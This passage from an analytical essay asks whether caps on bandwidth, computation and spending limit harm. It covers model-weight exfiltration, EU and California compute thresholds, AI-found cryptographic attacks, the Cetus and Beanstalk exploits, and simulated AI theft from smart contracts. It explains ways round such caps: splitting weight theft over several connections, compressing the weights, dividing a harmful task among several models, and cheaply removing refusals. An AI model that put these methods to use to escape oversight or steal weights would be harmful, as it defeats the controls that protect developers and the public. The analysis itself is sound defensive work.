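A byte counter can also miss information carried by the timing of a message, which matters when the secret is small. Issa and colleagues cite research in which the timing of someone's keystrokes reduced the number of passwords an attacker had to try by a factor of at least 250. The timing revealed about 8 bits that a byte counter would not record, which is enough to matter for a password but hardly matters for a terabyte of model weights.

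Theft takes 100 days only if all routes out of the building share one cap. If ten connections each have their own daily allowance of 10 gigabytes, a thief can take the weights in ten days. Because the allowance renews daily, the cap only delays the theft, so somebody has to notice it before all the weights are gone.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" alongside stricter protections for its Claude Opus 4 model. The controls limit the flow of data out of the systems that hold its model weights. Anthropic said the large size of the weights helps defenders, because unusual traffic can reveal a theft in progress and security systems can then block it. Its accompanying report lists the controls among its defences against non-state attackers.

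The announcement gives no figure for the limit. Anthropic's goal is to eventually set it so low that even an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into the company's systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights undetected. Anthropic also says that introducing the controls forced it to understand how data leaves its systems. Premise 3 requires that knowledge, because a cap works only if it covers every route.

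How long the theft takes depends on the file's compressed size. If a thief can shrink the terabyte to 700 gigabytes without losing anything, the theft takes 70 days instead of 100. A thief may also accept a less precise copy. If the file stores each weight in 16 bits and a 4-bit version works nearly as well, the thief needs only 250 gigabytes, which takes 25 days.

A rival may not need the weights, because it can train its own model on another model's outputs, a method called distillation. Desai and colleagues note that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Those outputs leave the company as ordinary answers to users, so a cap low enough to stop them would also stop the service.

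## Computation: combined outputs, legal thresholds and codebreaking

Distillation, like every other way of building or running an AI model, takes computation. Computation is fairly easy to meter because a chip can do only so many operations per second, and two laws already use it to decide which models need extra scrutiny. How much harm a cap on computation prevents depends on how the results of separate runs combine.

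### Repeated attempts and assembled parts

Suppose an AI system has a 0.1% chance of completing some harmful task each time it tries. Adding up the chances for 100 attempts gives 10%. If the attempts are independent and one success does all the damage, the true chance is slightly lower:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

Adding the chances of success overstates the chance of at least one success because it counts an outcome with two successes twice. The gap grows with the number of attempts. For 1,000 attempts, the sum is 100% but the true chance is 63%. Harm from repeated attempts is therefore subadditive, and a limit based on the sum is stricter than necessary.

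Adding up the separate chances gives the wrong total if each failure helps the next attempt. A lock with three digits has 1,000 codes, so a single guess has a 0.1% chance and 100 different guesses have a 10% chance. But suppose the lock shows which digits of a wrong guess are correct. Someone who tries 000, 111, 222 and so on up to 999 learns every digit and can open the lock by the eleventh guess. Adding up the separate chances for 11 guesses gives only 1.1%. To get the right total, we have to estimate each guess's chance given the earlier results, as in Wang's risk budget.

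If, however, a weapon needs five parts and each of five AI systems can make a different one, no system achieves anything alone, but together they produce the whole weapon. The harms counted separately add up to zero, as they do for the two halves of the company's secret.

An attacker may need several attempts at each part. Suppose each run has a 10% chance of producing a working part, and the attacker divides the runs evenly among the five parts.

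| Runs in total | Runs per part | Chance of getting all five parts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.001% |
| 25 | 5 | 1.2% |
| 50 | 10 | 12% |
| 100 | 20 | 52% |
| 200 | 40 | 93% |

Doubling the runs from 25 to 50 makes success about ten times as likely, but doubling them from 100 to 200 less than doubles the chance. The same task is therefore superadditive at first and subadditive later. A cap of 25 runs would prevent most of the harm, but a cap of 200 would prevent very little.

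These figures assume that the attacker can test each part separately and keep the ones that work. If the attacker can only test all five parts together, and each test uses them up, 100 runs allow 20 complete attempts, with a 0.02% chance of success. In this example, preventing separate tests therefore helps far more than halving the number of runs, which would reduce the chance of success from 52% to 12%.

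### Teams of agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured how well AI agents combine their work, though on ordinary tasks instead of harmful ones. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and a program merged their answers. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, debated with each other, or did both. The study covered 260 combinations of model, set-up and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team's total step limit was the same as the single agent's.

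| Type of task | Worst team, compared with a single agent | Best team, compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis suits a team because several agents can look into different questions at once. The Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, putting the stone in place and crafting the wall. A team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting needed to be done separately, and used much of its allowance on messages.

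The figures for software and command-line tasks come from only 20 tasks per combination, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The study matched the maximum number of steps, not the number used, and reports that coordination added 58% to 515% to a single agent's workload. Some of the gain in financial analysis may therefore come from extra work.

Kim and colleagues reported that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures are estimates, based on transcripts, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. By their more direct measure, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents did.

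The newest models in that study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but later work with stronger models found a similar pattern. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of up to four agents. On command-line tasks, a single agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 76.7% of the time, while three existing team methods succeeded 67.5% to 71.5% of the time. On a set of everyday tasks, the single agent scored 53.6 and the paper's own team method scored 71.8.

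They explain the difference by looking at how the steps of a task depend on each other. A task suits a team if cutting a few of these links would separate it into self-contained parts. The everyday tasks had about three such links on average, and the coding tasks had fewer. Raising the limit from four agents to six lowered the score on everyday tasks from 71.8 to 64.0 and nearly doubled the number of tokens. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in building web applications, the number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose as more were added.

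For someone setting a cap on computation, how much scores vary for the same number of tokens matters more than the scores themselves. On the everyday tasks, the best team used about as many tokens as the single agent, 188 million against 191 million, yet scored a third higher. A safe value for F(B), the most harm possible with a budget of B, has to be based on the best organisation anybody might find, which is hard to know. A formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results picked the best set-up for 87% of the combinations they had held back, but it explained only 37% of the variation in scores.

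Poor results for teams on these benchmarks are also limited evidence about what agents can do by combining separate parts. A single agent could attempt each whole task, so a team was useful only if its benefits outweighed the losses from dividing the work. When a task requires skills or access that no single agent has, even an inefficient team can do better than an agent working alone.

### Computation thresholds in law

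Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model counts as posing a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). The developer must assess and reduce those risks. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, as the trade publication PPC Land explains. The rules for AI models became enforceable in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

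California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers whose models exceed it must publish information about those models and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

Both laws allow developers to exceed the threshold, but doing so triggers duties. Both still depend on a running total of computation, so what that total leaves out affects which models they cover.

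The AI Act's cumulative total includes computation meant to improve a model before its release, according to the recitals, which explain the legal text. Examples are the main training run, later fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data. California's total also includes computation for fine-tuning and other substantial changes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on estimating the AI Act's total, either from the hardware used or from the model's architecture.

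The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed in use and the running time. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of full speed for 30 days, do about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU's threshold. The architecture method uses the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter (model weight) for each token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold.

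Suppose a company trains five models of this size. Training them takes 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations in total, but the threshold applies to each model separately, so none crosses it. If the models are similar, this may not matter much, since five mediocre chess players working together do not play like a grandmaster. But if each model specialises in a different part of a dangerous task, the five can make a weapon together. A pooled total for the company would include all their training, but it would not measure whether the models complement each other.

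Companies that modify someone else's model raise a similar problem. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on the duties of a model's provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For models with systemic risk whose original training computation is unknown, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

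Suppose three companies modify a model in turn, and each adds 30% of the original computation. If each counts only its own work, none becomes a provider, although together they have added 90%. If the original computation was 3 × 10²⁵, they have added 2.7 × 10²⁵, which would be well over the threshold for a new model. A modification can also be dangerous without much computation. Removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the model.

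Computation used after release does not count towards either threshold, yet it can greatly increase what a model achieves. One way to use it is to generate many answers and keep the best. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each independent try, it has about a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 5,000 tries, though something must be able to recognise the correct answer.

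Running a model can use as much computation as training it. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the model with 100 billion parameters uses as much computation to write 45 trillion tokens as it did in training. A million copies, each writing 50 tokens a second, would reach that number in about ten days without adding to the model's legal total.

The thresholds are still useful for choosing which models to examine first. Before a training run starts, developers know roughly how much computation it will take, and this is easier to estimate than how dangerous the model will be. The AI Act lets the Commission classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities, and lets it change the threshold. These powers would make little sense if 10²⁵ operations marked a fixed amount of harm.

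### Guessing a key

There are tasks for which a cap on computation does limit the chance of success. Suppose an attacker wants to read a message encrypted with a random 128-bit key and can do no better than try one key after another. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys. If the cap allows 2⁸⁰ trials, and the attacker never repeats a guess, the chance of success is

2⁸⁰ / 2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁴⁸

or about 1 in 281 trillion. Here the chances add up exactly, because only one key is correct and each guess rules out only itself. Dividing the work among many computers makes it faster but does not improve the odds per guess. If a thousand attackers each have an allowance of 2⁸⁰ trials and coordinate their guesses, the chance is still only 1 in 281 billion.

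The cap also allows plenty of useful work. A computer that tests a billion keys a second would take 38 million years to make 2⁸⁰ trials. Even if an attacker could test a key with a single operation, 10²⁵ operations would give only a 1 in 34 trillion chance of finding the key. A company could train a large AI model with the same amount of computation.

The chance of success also depends on how many different keys would be useful to the attacker, though. Suppose 2⁴⁰ devices, or about a trillion, each encrypt the same known message with their own key. The attacker can encrypt the message with a guessed key and compare the result with all trillion encrypted messages at once, so each trial has a trillion ways to succeed. Under the same cap, the chance of finding at least one key in 2⁸⁰ trials is then about 1 in 256.

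All these calculations assume that the attacker has to guess the key. If somebody discovers a faster method, the same amount of computation could be enough to find it.

### When someone finds a better attack

In July 2026 this happened to HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let people check who sent a message, and HAWK's designers wanted it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most schemes in use today. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Mythos Preview model found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

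HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker, but they did not know whether anyone could find one efficiently. Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. Several copies of the model worked as a team. One copy dropped the main idea too early, and another worked out how to use it.

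For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected number of steps needed to find a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. At a billion steps a second, the attack would take under five minutes instead of 585 years. A cap of 2⁵⁰ steps would have been about 16,000 times too low for the old attack, but it would let the new one find about 4,000 keys.

Harm per unit rose by a factor of 67 million, so premise 1 of the original derivation no longer held for any limit based on the old attack. An attacker also does not have to pay for the $100,000 of research. Once Anthropic had published the method, anyone could use it without repeating the work, and a meter on the attacker's computers would record only the last few minutes of computation.

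Nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems, so the discovery did no harm. It also did not make the larger versions practical to break. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimated number of basic operations needed to break HAWK-512 fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, a factor of about four trillion. The attack is still impractical because the designers had left a large margin.

The 128-bit key in the earlier example is also still safe if it belongs to AES, the most widely used encryption method. AES scrambles data in ten rounds when the key is this length. Mythos Preview sped up the best attack of its kind on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800, but did not break the full version. Another cipher, LEA, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on a 13-round version had required 2⁸⁶ units of work, and the model found one that takes less than an hour on a desktop computer.

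### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published further results, this time about the family of lattice problems behind current US standards for encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company had used unreleased Claude models. The main result is an attack for a quantum computer, and the computation it needs grows far more slowly with the size of the problem than cryptographers had believed possible.

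CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, calls the attack quasi-polynomial. This means that the number of steps for a problem of size n is roughly n raised to a multiple of log n, whereas an exponential attack might take 2ⁿ steps. The table compares the two, using an invented multiple of 20 for illustration.

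| Problem size n | Exponential attack, 2ⁿ steps | Quasi-polynomial attack, n^(20 × log₂ n) steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2²⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
| 16,384 | 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ | 2³⁹²⁰ |

The quasi-polynomial attack is much better than earlier attacks on large problems but much worse on small ones, which include the standards now in use. ML-KEM, which browsers and messaging apps use to agree on secret keys, has a fixed n of 256. Its stronger versions combine more blocks of that size instead of using the larger blocks that would favor the new attack. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest version with this attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks need.

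For any budget an attacker could have today, the results don't change the estimated chance of breaking ML-KEM, but they make that estimate less certain. The attack exploits lattice structure that earlier practical attacks mostly ignored, and CIRG expects others to improve it soon. Nobody yet knows whether an improved version would work at n = 256. CIRG also mentions separate attacks that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. These build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are.

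Some of Anthropic's results, however, strengthen the theory behind lattices without the special structure, and the company found no better attack on the main systems that use them. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. A failed search by a capable model is some reason to trust an existing limit, though a weaker one than a proof.

The advice that followed depends on which encryption an organisation already uses. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, told those already using the new standards to do nothing for now, since a rushed change could introduce mistakes. Two days later NIST (2026), the US agency that sets the standards, said it remained confident in them and urged organisations still using older encryption to switch faster. The older methods are more worrying because a quantum computer could break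 them with far fewer operations than the new attack needs.

NIST also called for cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections in light of AI's progress. CIRG recommends two measures that don't require anyone to predict how much computation the next attack will need: combining schemes based on different kinds of mathematics, so that a single discovery does not break them all, and designing systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly.

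Other discoveries may already affect systems in use. On 2 December, US security agencies announced that AI companies had told them of findings that weaken some current cryptography (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Without the details, outsiders cannot calculate how much computation an attack would now take.

### How quickly a cap goes out of date

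Harm per unit can also rise gradually, as AI systems learn to get more out of the same hardware. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this for AI research by giving AI models eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, while a separate AI agent, the same in every attempt, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

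The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, gave them the same coding agent and allowance, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it typically needed less than half the chip time to get equally good results. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times.

Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. If the trend lasts a year, the same chip time will do 16 times as much work. The 40-hour allowance would then have to shrink to two and a half hours to keep the results constant. But the doubling time could be anywhere from 1.7 to 5 months, so the cut needed after a year might be anywhere from 5-fold to 130-fold.

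The same experiments show a much slower trend in the quality of the models' final results, which has doubled relative to the experts' only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models are reaching a given result much sooner, but the best result they can reach within the allowance is improving more slowly. The three-month figure is the relevant one if the harm comes from reaching a known level of ability, but the slower figure may be a better guide if it comes from going beyond what anyone has achieved.

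The allowance counted the time that experiments ran on the chip but not the tokens the model used to decide what to try. The model could use tokens freely within a 120-hour limit, so some of the efficiency gain may come from extra thinking that was not counted. The problems were also easy to check and gave quick feedback, so progress could be different on slower kinds of research.

TasteVal illustrates what it would take to keep a cap up to date, although it doesn't measure harm and its figures shouldn't be applied directly to the EU's threshold or to codebreaking. If harm per unit doubles every d months, the cap has to halve every d months to keep the same limit on harm. Regulators could in principle follow even a fast trend on a published schedule, if it is steady. They could not have done so for HAWK-256. In 60 hours, Mythos Preview reduced the computation needed for the attack by a factor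 of 67 million, and a cap that halved every three months would take six and a half years to fall by that much.

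## The Cetus theft: typed assets and a loss no budget limited

On 22 May 2025, an attacker used a flaw in the software of Cetus, a cryptocurrency exchange, to take about $223 million. Unlike HAWK, which nobody was relying on when its weakness came to light, Cetus was holding hundreds of millions of dollars at the time. BlockSec's *#1 Cetus Incident* (2026) calls the theft the largest hack of 2025 in decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain provide the services of banks and brokers.

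Cetus runs on the Sui blockchain, and its programs are written in Move, a language that treats money much as Khan's library treats a budget. Move's types let a program split money, merge it or pass it on, but not copy it. None of the published analyses reports that these types failed during the theft.

### Assets and receipts

Trail of Bits' *How Sui Move rethinks flash loan security* describes four "abilities" that a Move programmer can give a type to control what programs may do with its values. One lets a program copy a value, another lets it discard the value, and the other two let it keep the value on the blockchain after the transaction ends. Coins have only the last two, so, as with linear types, a program can neither copy nor discard them. The compiler checks these rules, and Sui checks them again when somebody publishes a program, in case they bypassed the compiler by writing the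 low-level code by hand.

A type with no abilities is stricter still, because a program can't even keep the value. The program has to pass the value to a function that takes it apart before the transaction ends, or the whole transaction fails. The Move Book's *Pattern* calls such a value a hot potato and gives flash loans as the standard example.

A flash loan is a loan that the borrower takes out and repays within one blockchain transaction. The lender needs no collateral, because the transaction either takes effect completely or not at all, so if the repayment fails, the loan doesn't go through either. Traders use flash loans to profit from price differences, for instance by borrowing dollars, buying a token on one exchange, selling it for more on another and repaying the loan from the proceeds.

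In Move, the lender hands over the coins with a receipt that has no abilities. Only the lender's code can take the receipt apart, so the borrower has to call the repayment function. In the example Trail of Bits reviews, this function compares the returned coins with the amount on the receipt. The types guarantee that this comparison runs, which in turn ensures that the borrower repays that amount.

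Move's receipts improve on Ethereum, where lenders usually have to rely on their own checks while the program runs. Trail of Bits gives the example of Fei Protocol, which lost $80 million in 2022 when a hacker borrowed funds and withdrew the collateral before the system had recorded the loan.

Cetus used them too. Its money sits in pools, each of which holds two kinds of token that traders can swap for each other. The tokens come from depositors, and each depositor receives a "position", which records a number called liquidity. The higher the number, the more the depositor can withdraw. Cetus' *Data Structure* gives the types for a position and for the receipt from a flash swap, which is a trade that the customer pays for later in the same transaction. In shortened form, they are:

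```
struct Position has key, store { liquidity: u128 }
struct FlashSwapReceipt { pay_amount: u64 }
```

The receipt has no abilities, and the code in Cetus' *Swap and Preswap* passes it to a repayment function, as the pattern requires. Depositors get a similar receipt that records how much they have to pay in. Cetus' *Repay the receipt about add liquidity* describes the function that collects this amount.

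A position has Move's `key` and `store` abilities but not `copy` or `drop`, so nobody can copy or discard it. Its liquidity, however, is an ordinary number, and Move's types don't determine what that number should be.

### One transaction

The attacker repeated the same procedure in many pools. Dedaub's *The Cetus AMM $200M Hack* (2025) goes through one of the transactions, and BlockSec gives its exact amounts. The two tokens are SUI (the blockchain's own currency) and haSUI.

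| Step | What the attacker has afterwards | What the attacker owes |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow haSUI | 10,024,321 haSUI | 10,024,321 haSUI |
| Swap it for SUI | 5,765,125 SUI | 10,024,321 haSUI |
| Pay in one unit and receive a position | 5,765,125 SUI and a huge claim on the pool | 10,024,321 haSUI |
| Withdraw tokens against the claim | 5,765,125 SUI and enough haSUI to repay | 10,024,321 haSUI |
| Repay the loan | 5,765,125 SUI | Nothing |

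The software went wrong at the third step. The attacker paid in a single unit, the smallest amount the software can record, and received a position with a liquidity of about 10³⁴. According to BlockSec, the swap had already used up the borrowed haSUI, so the attacker must have repaid the loan with haSUI withdrawn from the pool using this falsely credited liquidity.

The software calculates the deposit using numbers of up to 256 binary digits. One step multiplies a number by 2⁶⁴, which is safe only if the number is below 2¹⁹². Otherwise, its leading digits drop off, as when a car's odometer goes from 99,999 to 00,000. Move stops a program when an ordinary multiplication gets too large, but Cetus multiplied by shifting digits to the left, which Move doesn't check. Cetus had added its own check, but with the wrong limit. The check let through a number slightly above 2¹⁹², the shift removed nearly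 all of its value, and the software calculated a required deposit of one unit.

From Dedaub's published values, the correct deposit works out to about 3 × 10²⁵ units. The amount field can't hold a number above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so the software should have rejected the transaction.

### What the types protected

Every guarantee of the type system held. The attacker did not copy or destroy any coins, and paid both the debt recorded in the flash-swap receipt and the one-unit debt recorded in the deposit receipt. The position was genuine, issued by Cetus's own code.

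The rule against copying and discarding coins means that a transaction cannot change the total. Leaving aside fees, for each token,

pool's coins before + attacker's coins before = pool's coins after + attacker's coins after

This equation holds whether the attacker takes nothing or everything. It rules out counterfeiting but allows any transfer between owners. The deposit calculation was supposed to determine which transfers were legitimate, and Move's types don't cover that.

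A stricter accounting rule might not have caught the error either. The security firm Zellic audited the code shortly before the theft, and Zellic's *Component* lists the rules a pool should obey. One is that flash swaps must be repaid before the transaction ends, and they were. Another is that the pool's total liquidity must equal the sum of the active positions. A false position can also satisfy that rule if the software adds the same false number to the total.

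### Borrowed money

Premise 1 of the original derivation is that each unit spent can do only a limited amount of harm. In a pool that works properly, a depositor can take out roughly what they put in, so a deposit of one unit is harmless. At Cetus, the attacker got 5.8 million SUI for one unit. The only limit on harm per unit was the amount of money in the pool, and the attacker could then move to the next pool.

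The flash loan also made the attacker's own wealth irrelevant. Sui's *Flash Loans*, which describes another exchange on the same blockchain, says that a customer can borrow everything a pool owns. Someone who can afford only the transaction fee can therefore trade with borrowed millions. If the borrowed tokens carry votes, the borrower may be able to use those too.

If the agent that pays invoices from a $500 account could also take out flash loans, its owner could still lose at most $500 from the account, but other people could lose far more. A spending cap limits only the account owner's losses, and at Cetus the depositors lost money.

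A meter that counted borrowed money as spending would have blocked the example transaction. But the attacker wrote the transaction and had no reason to give it a budget, so Cetus would have had to impose the limit.

One way to do that is to cap what can leave the pools. According to The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library*, Cetus disabled its main pools within 30 minutes of the start of the attack. If the pools together could have paid out no more than $10 million, net of deposits, in any half hour, the attacker would have taken at most $10 million instead of $223 million, even with the arithmetic error in place. This is the F(B) method again. The cap has to apply to the pools' combined outflow, since fifty pools with separate $10 million caps could lose $500 million.

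Such a cap would make honest depositors wait whenever many of them wanted to withdraw at once, which is likely to be when they are most worried about their money. The cap also needs reliable prices. BlockSec's figures imply that the swap in the example pushed the pool's price down by a factor of about a million (the software stores the square root of the price, which fell by a factor of 1,029). If the exchange had used that price to convert withdrawals into dollars, it could have valued some of the stolen tokens at almost nothing.

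### Was it only an arithmetic bug?

Cetus, Dedaub and BlockSec all trace the theft to the faulty check. The cause was a bug in one function, not a failure of budgeting. With the right number in that function, Move's types and the flash loan would have done no harm, so the theft is no reason to give up typed assets.

But a budget counts what an action is charged, so it limits harm only if every system that handles the money charges correctly. Khan's library had the same problem, on a far smaller scale, with model providers that under-report usage. Cetus's deposit function charged one unit instead of 3 × 10²⁵, and no cap is useful when charges are wrong by that much. The error was also in Cetus's code, so even a perfectly checked customer budget could not have shown whether Cetus's prices were right.

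The error got through several audits. Dedaub reports that the audit firm OtterSec found a very similar flaw in early 2023, in a version of the code for another blockchain, and the developers fixed it by adding a check. When they moved the code to Sui a few months later, they introduced the faulty version of that check, and audits by OtterSec and MoveBit missed it. Six weeks before the theft, *CetusProtocol* (Lee and Hwang, 2025), the report on Zellic's audit, listed only three findings, all in the lowest category. Dedaub suggests that the library containing the function may have been outside the audits' scope.

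Mathematical proof could have caught the error, and Dedaub recommends it for critical calculations. A proof that the deposit function always charges enough would restore premise 1 for that function. Every other contract that handles the money would still need its own proof, and the mistakes vary. In November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million from another exchange, Balancer, by exploiting a calculation that rounded in the wrong direction. BlockSec reports that UNCX Network lost about $807,000 in October 2026 because its software mixed up deposits made at different rates.

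### Freezing and recovery

About 80 minutes after the attack began, Sui's validators, who run the computers that process its transactions, started voting to reject any transaction from the attacker's addresses. Once validators with more than a third of the voting weight had agreed, about $162 million was frozen at those addresses. The attacker had already moved roughly $60 million to Ethereum, where Sui's validators could not block it.

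The attacker still held the frozen coins, and Move's ownership rules protect whoever holds a coin. To recover the money, the validators voted on a change to Sui itself that would let another address act as the attacker's for exactly two transactions. The Sui Foundation, which organised the vote but left out its own share, reported that validators with 90.9% of the voting weight were in favour. The money went to a wallet that needed four of six keys to open, and Cetus, the foundation and OtterSec held two keys each.

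Cetus added $7 million from its reserves and a $30 million loan from the foundation, according to Unchained. When the exchange reopened, depositors had recovered 85% to 99% of their holdings, depending on the pool, and Cetus set aside 15% of its own token to make up the rest.

The ability to undo a transfer reduces the harm it can do, as Railway's 48-hour period does for deleted databases. At Cetus, it cut the loss from $223 million to about $61 million, before compensation. But undoing the transfers required a few organisations to have the power to override the ledger, which many blockchain users object to. In *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, Jakobson interviewed Aryan Sheikhalian of the investment firm CMT Digital, who called the validators' choice pragmatic but worried about the precedent of freezing first and making the rules later.

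The recovery also missed some money in transit. On the day of the theft, the attacker sent funds towards Ethereum and left most of those transfers unclaimed. In October 2026, a bot that completes other people's forgotten transfers for a possible tip delivered about $392,000 to the attacker's wallet, according to Onchain Diary's *Sui Bridge Claim Bot Paid the Cetus Hacker $392K*. The transfers were validly signed, and the bot sent the money to the address specified in them without checking whose it was.

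### What AI agents can take, and at what cost

No source suggests that AI played a part in the Cetus theft. But in December 2025, Anthropic published a study in which Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured how much AI agents could steal from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain. They ran all the tests on simulated copies of blockchains, so no real money moved.

The researchers first gave ten models 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. The models stole a simulated $550 million from 207 of them. Some models might have known about the older attacks from their training data, so the researchers also looked separately at contracts that attackers had exploited after that data ended. Three models together stole up to $4.6 million from 19 of these contracts, just over half. Two of the 19 accounted for 92% of the money.

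Finding a flaw nobody knows about is a harder test. The researchers gave both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 one attempt at each of 2,849 recently published contracts with no known flaws. The two models found the same number of new, profitable flaws.

| GPT-5's search for new flaws | |
|---|---|
| Contracts searched | 2,849 |
| Average cost per contract | $1.22 |
| Total cost | $3,476 |
| New flaws that made money | 2 |
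| Simulated takings | $3,694 |
| Profit | $218 |

On average, each dollar spent on computing yielded about $1.06 in theft. This average makes the search look almost harmless because it mostly reflects contracts where the agent found nothing. One of the two flaws was worth about $2,500, some 2,000 times the average cost of a run. It would have been worth nearly $19,000 a few months earlier, when there was more money to take. Four days after the agent found the other flaw, a real attacker discovered it independently and took about $1,000.

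The amount taken from a contract depended mainly on how much money it held, and the researchers found no meaningful link to the complexity of its code. A computing budget is therefore a poor guide to the possible loss. On one of the benchmark contracts, GPT-5 took $1.1 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million through the same flaw, because Opus went on to attack every pool the flaw affected. Even if the Opus run had cost $100, it would have taken $35,000 for every dollar spent.

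The simulations probably make theft look somewhat easier than it is, because each agent started with a million units of the blockchain's currency, far more than most thieves have. A flash loan can replace some of that money, but only for one transaction.

Harm per unit of computing is also rising. Xiao and colleagues estimate that an attacker could get about 3.4 times as many successful attacks from the same computing budget as six months earlier. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues repeated the benchmark in May with 12 newer cases. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all of them and took $35 million in simulation, about 75% more than the next best model. Among Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, the simulated amount taken had doubled every 0.7 months.

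Real attackers had already used these flaws, so the $35 million measures skill at exploiting contracts known to be vulnerable. A few contracts holding large sums can also account for most of the total. The figure doesn't show how much an agent would earn by searching contracts at random. The 2025 search is better evidence of that, but the models it used are now more than a year old.

The owner of a contract can buy the same search. At $1.22 a run, an exchange that holds $200 million could have its code examined thousands of times before release for less than the price of a car. But defenders also have to fix the flaws they find before somebody else exploits them, which can be harder. According to OECD's *Boltz Suspends Bitcoin Swap Services After AI-Assisted Cyber Attacks* (2026), Boltz, a service for swapping Bitcoin, closed its swaps indefinitely in August 2026 because attackers using AI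 were finding flaws faster than it could repair them. Its users' funds were safe, so a count of stolen customer money would be zero, even though the users had lost the service.

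## Voting and self-copying programs: harm that starts at a threshold

The Cetus attacker needed a mistake in the code. Three years earlier, on 17 April 2022, somebody emptied another cryptocurrency project, Beanstalk, by winning a vote. The attacker needed at least two-thirds of the votes to take everything, and would have got nothing that day with a smaller share.

A budget can prevent this kind of harm if it keeps the total below the threshold, as inspectors try to do with plutonium. Self-copying programs are harder to limit because their threshold depends on how many further copies each copy makes, which has little to do with the resources they were given at the start.

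### Two-thirds of the vote

Beanstalk issued a digital coin, the Bean, meant to be worth a dollar. People who deposited Beans or certain related tokens received votes on changes to the project's software. gmhacker.eth's *Hack Analysis* describes two ways to pass a change. An ordinary proposal needed a majority when voting closed. An emergency proposal needed two-thirds but could take effect while voting was still open, once it was at least 24 hours old.

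The attacker first deposited about 212,000 Beans, which gave them enough votes to submit proposals, according to Beanstalk's founders. One proposal contained code that would send the project's funds to the attacker, and another would donate $250,000 to Ukraine. The founders thought both proposals were the same donation, which they found strange but harmless.

A day later the attacker took out flash loans of $1 billion in three currencies pegged to the dollar and about $44 million in two other tokens. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* traces the money on the blockchain. The attacker turned it into deposits that carried votes, passed the emergency proposal, took the funds and repaid the loans, all in one transaction. The fee on the $1 billion was $900,000, which the attacker could pay out of the stolen money.

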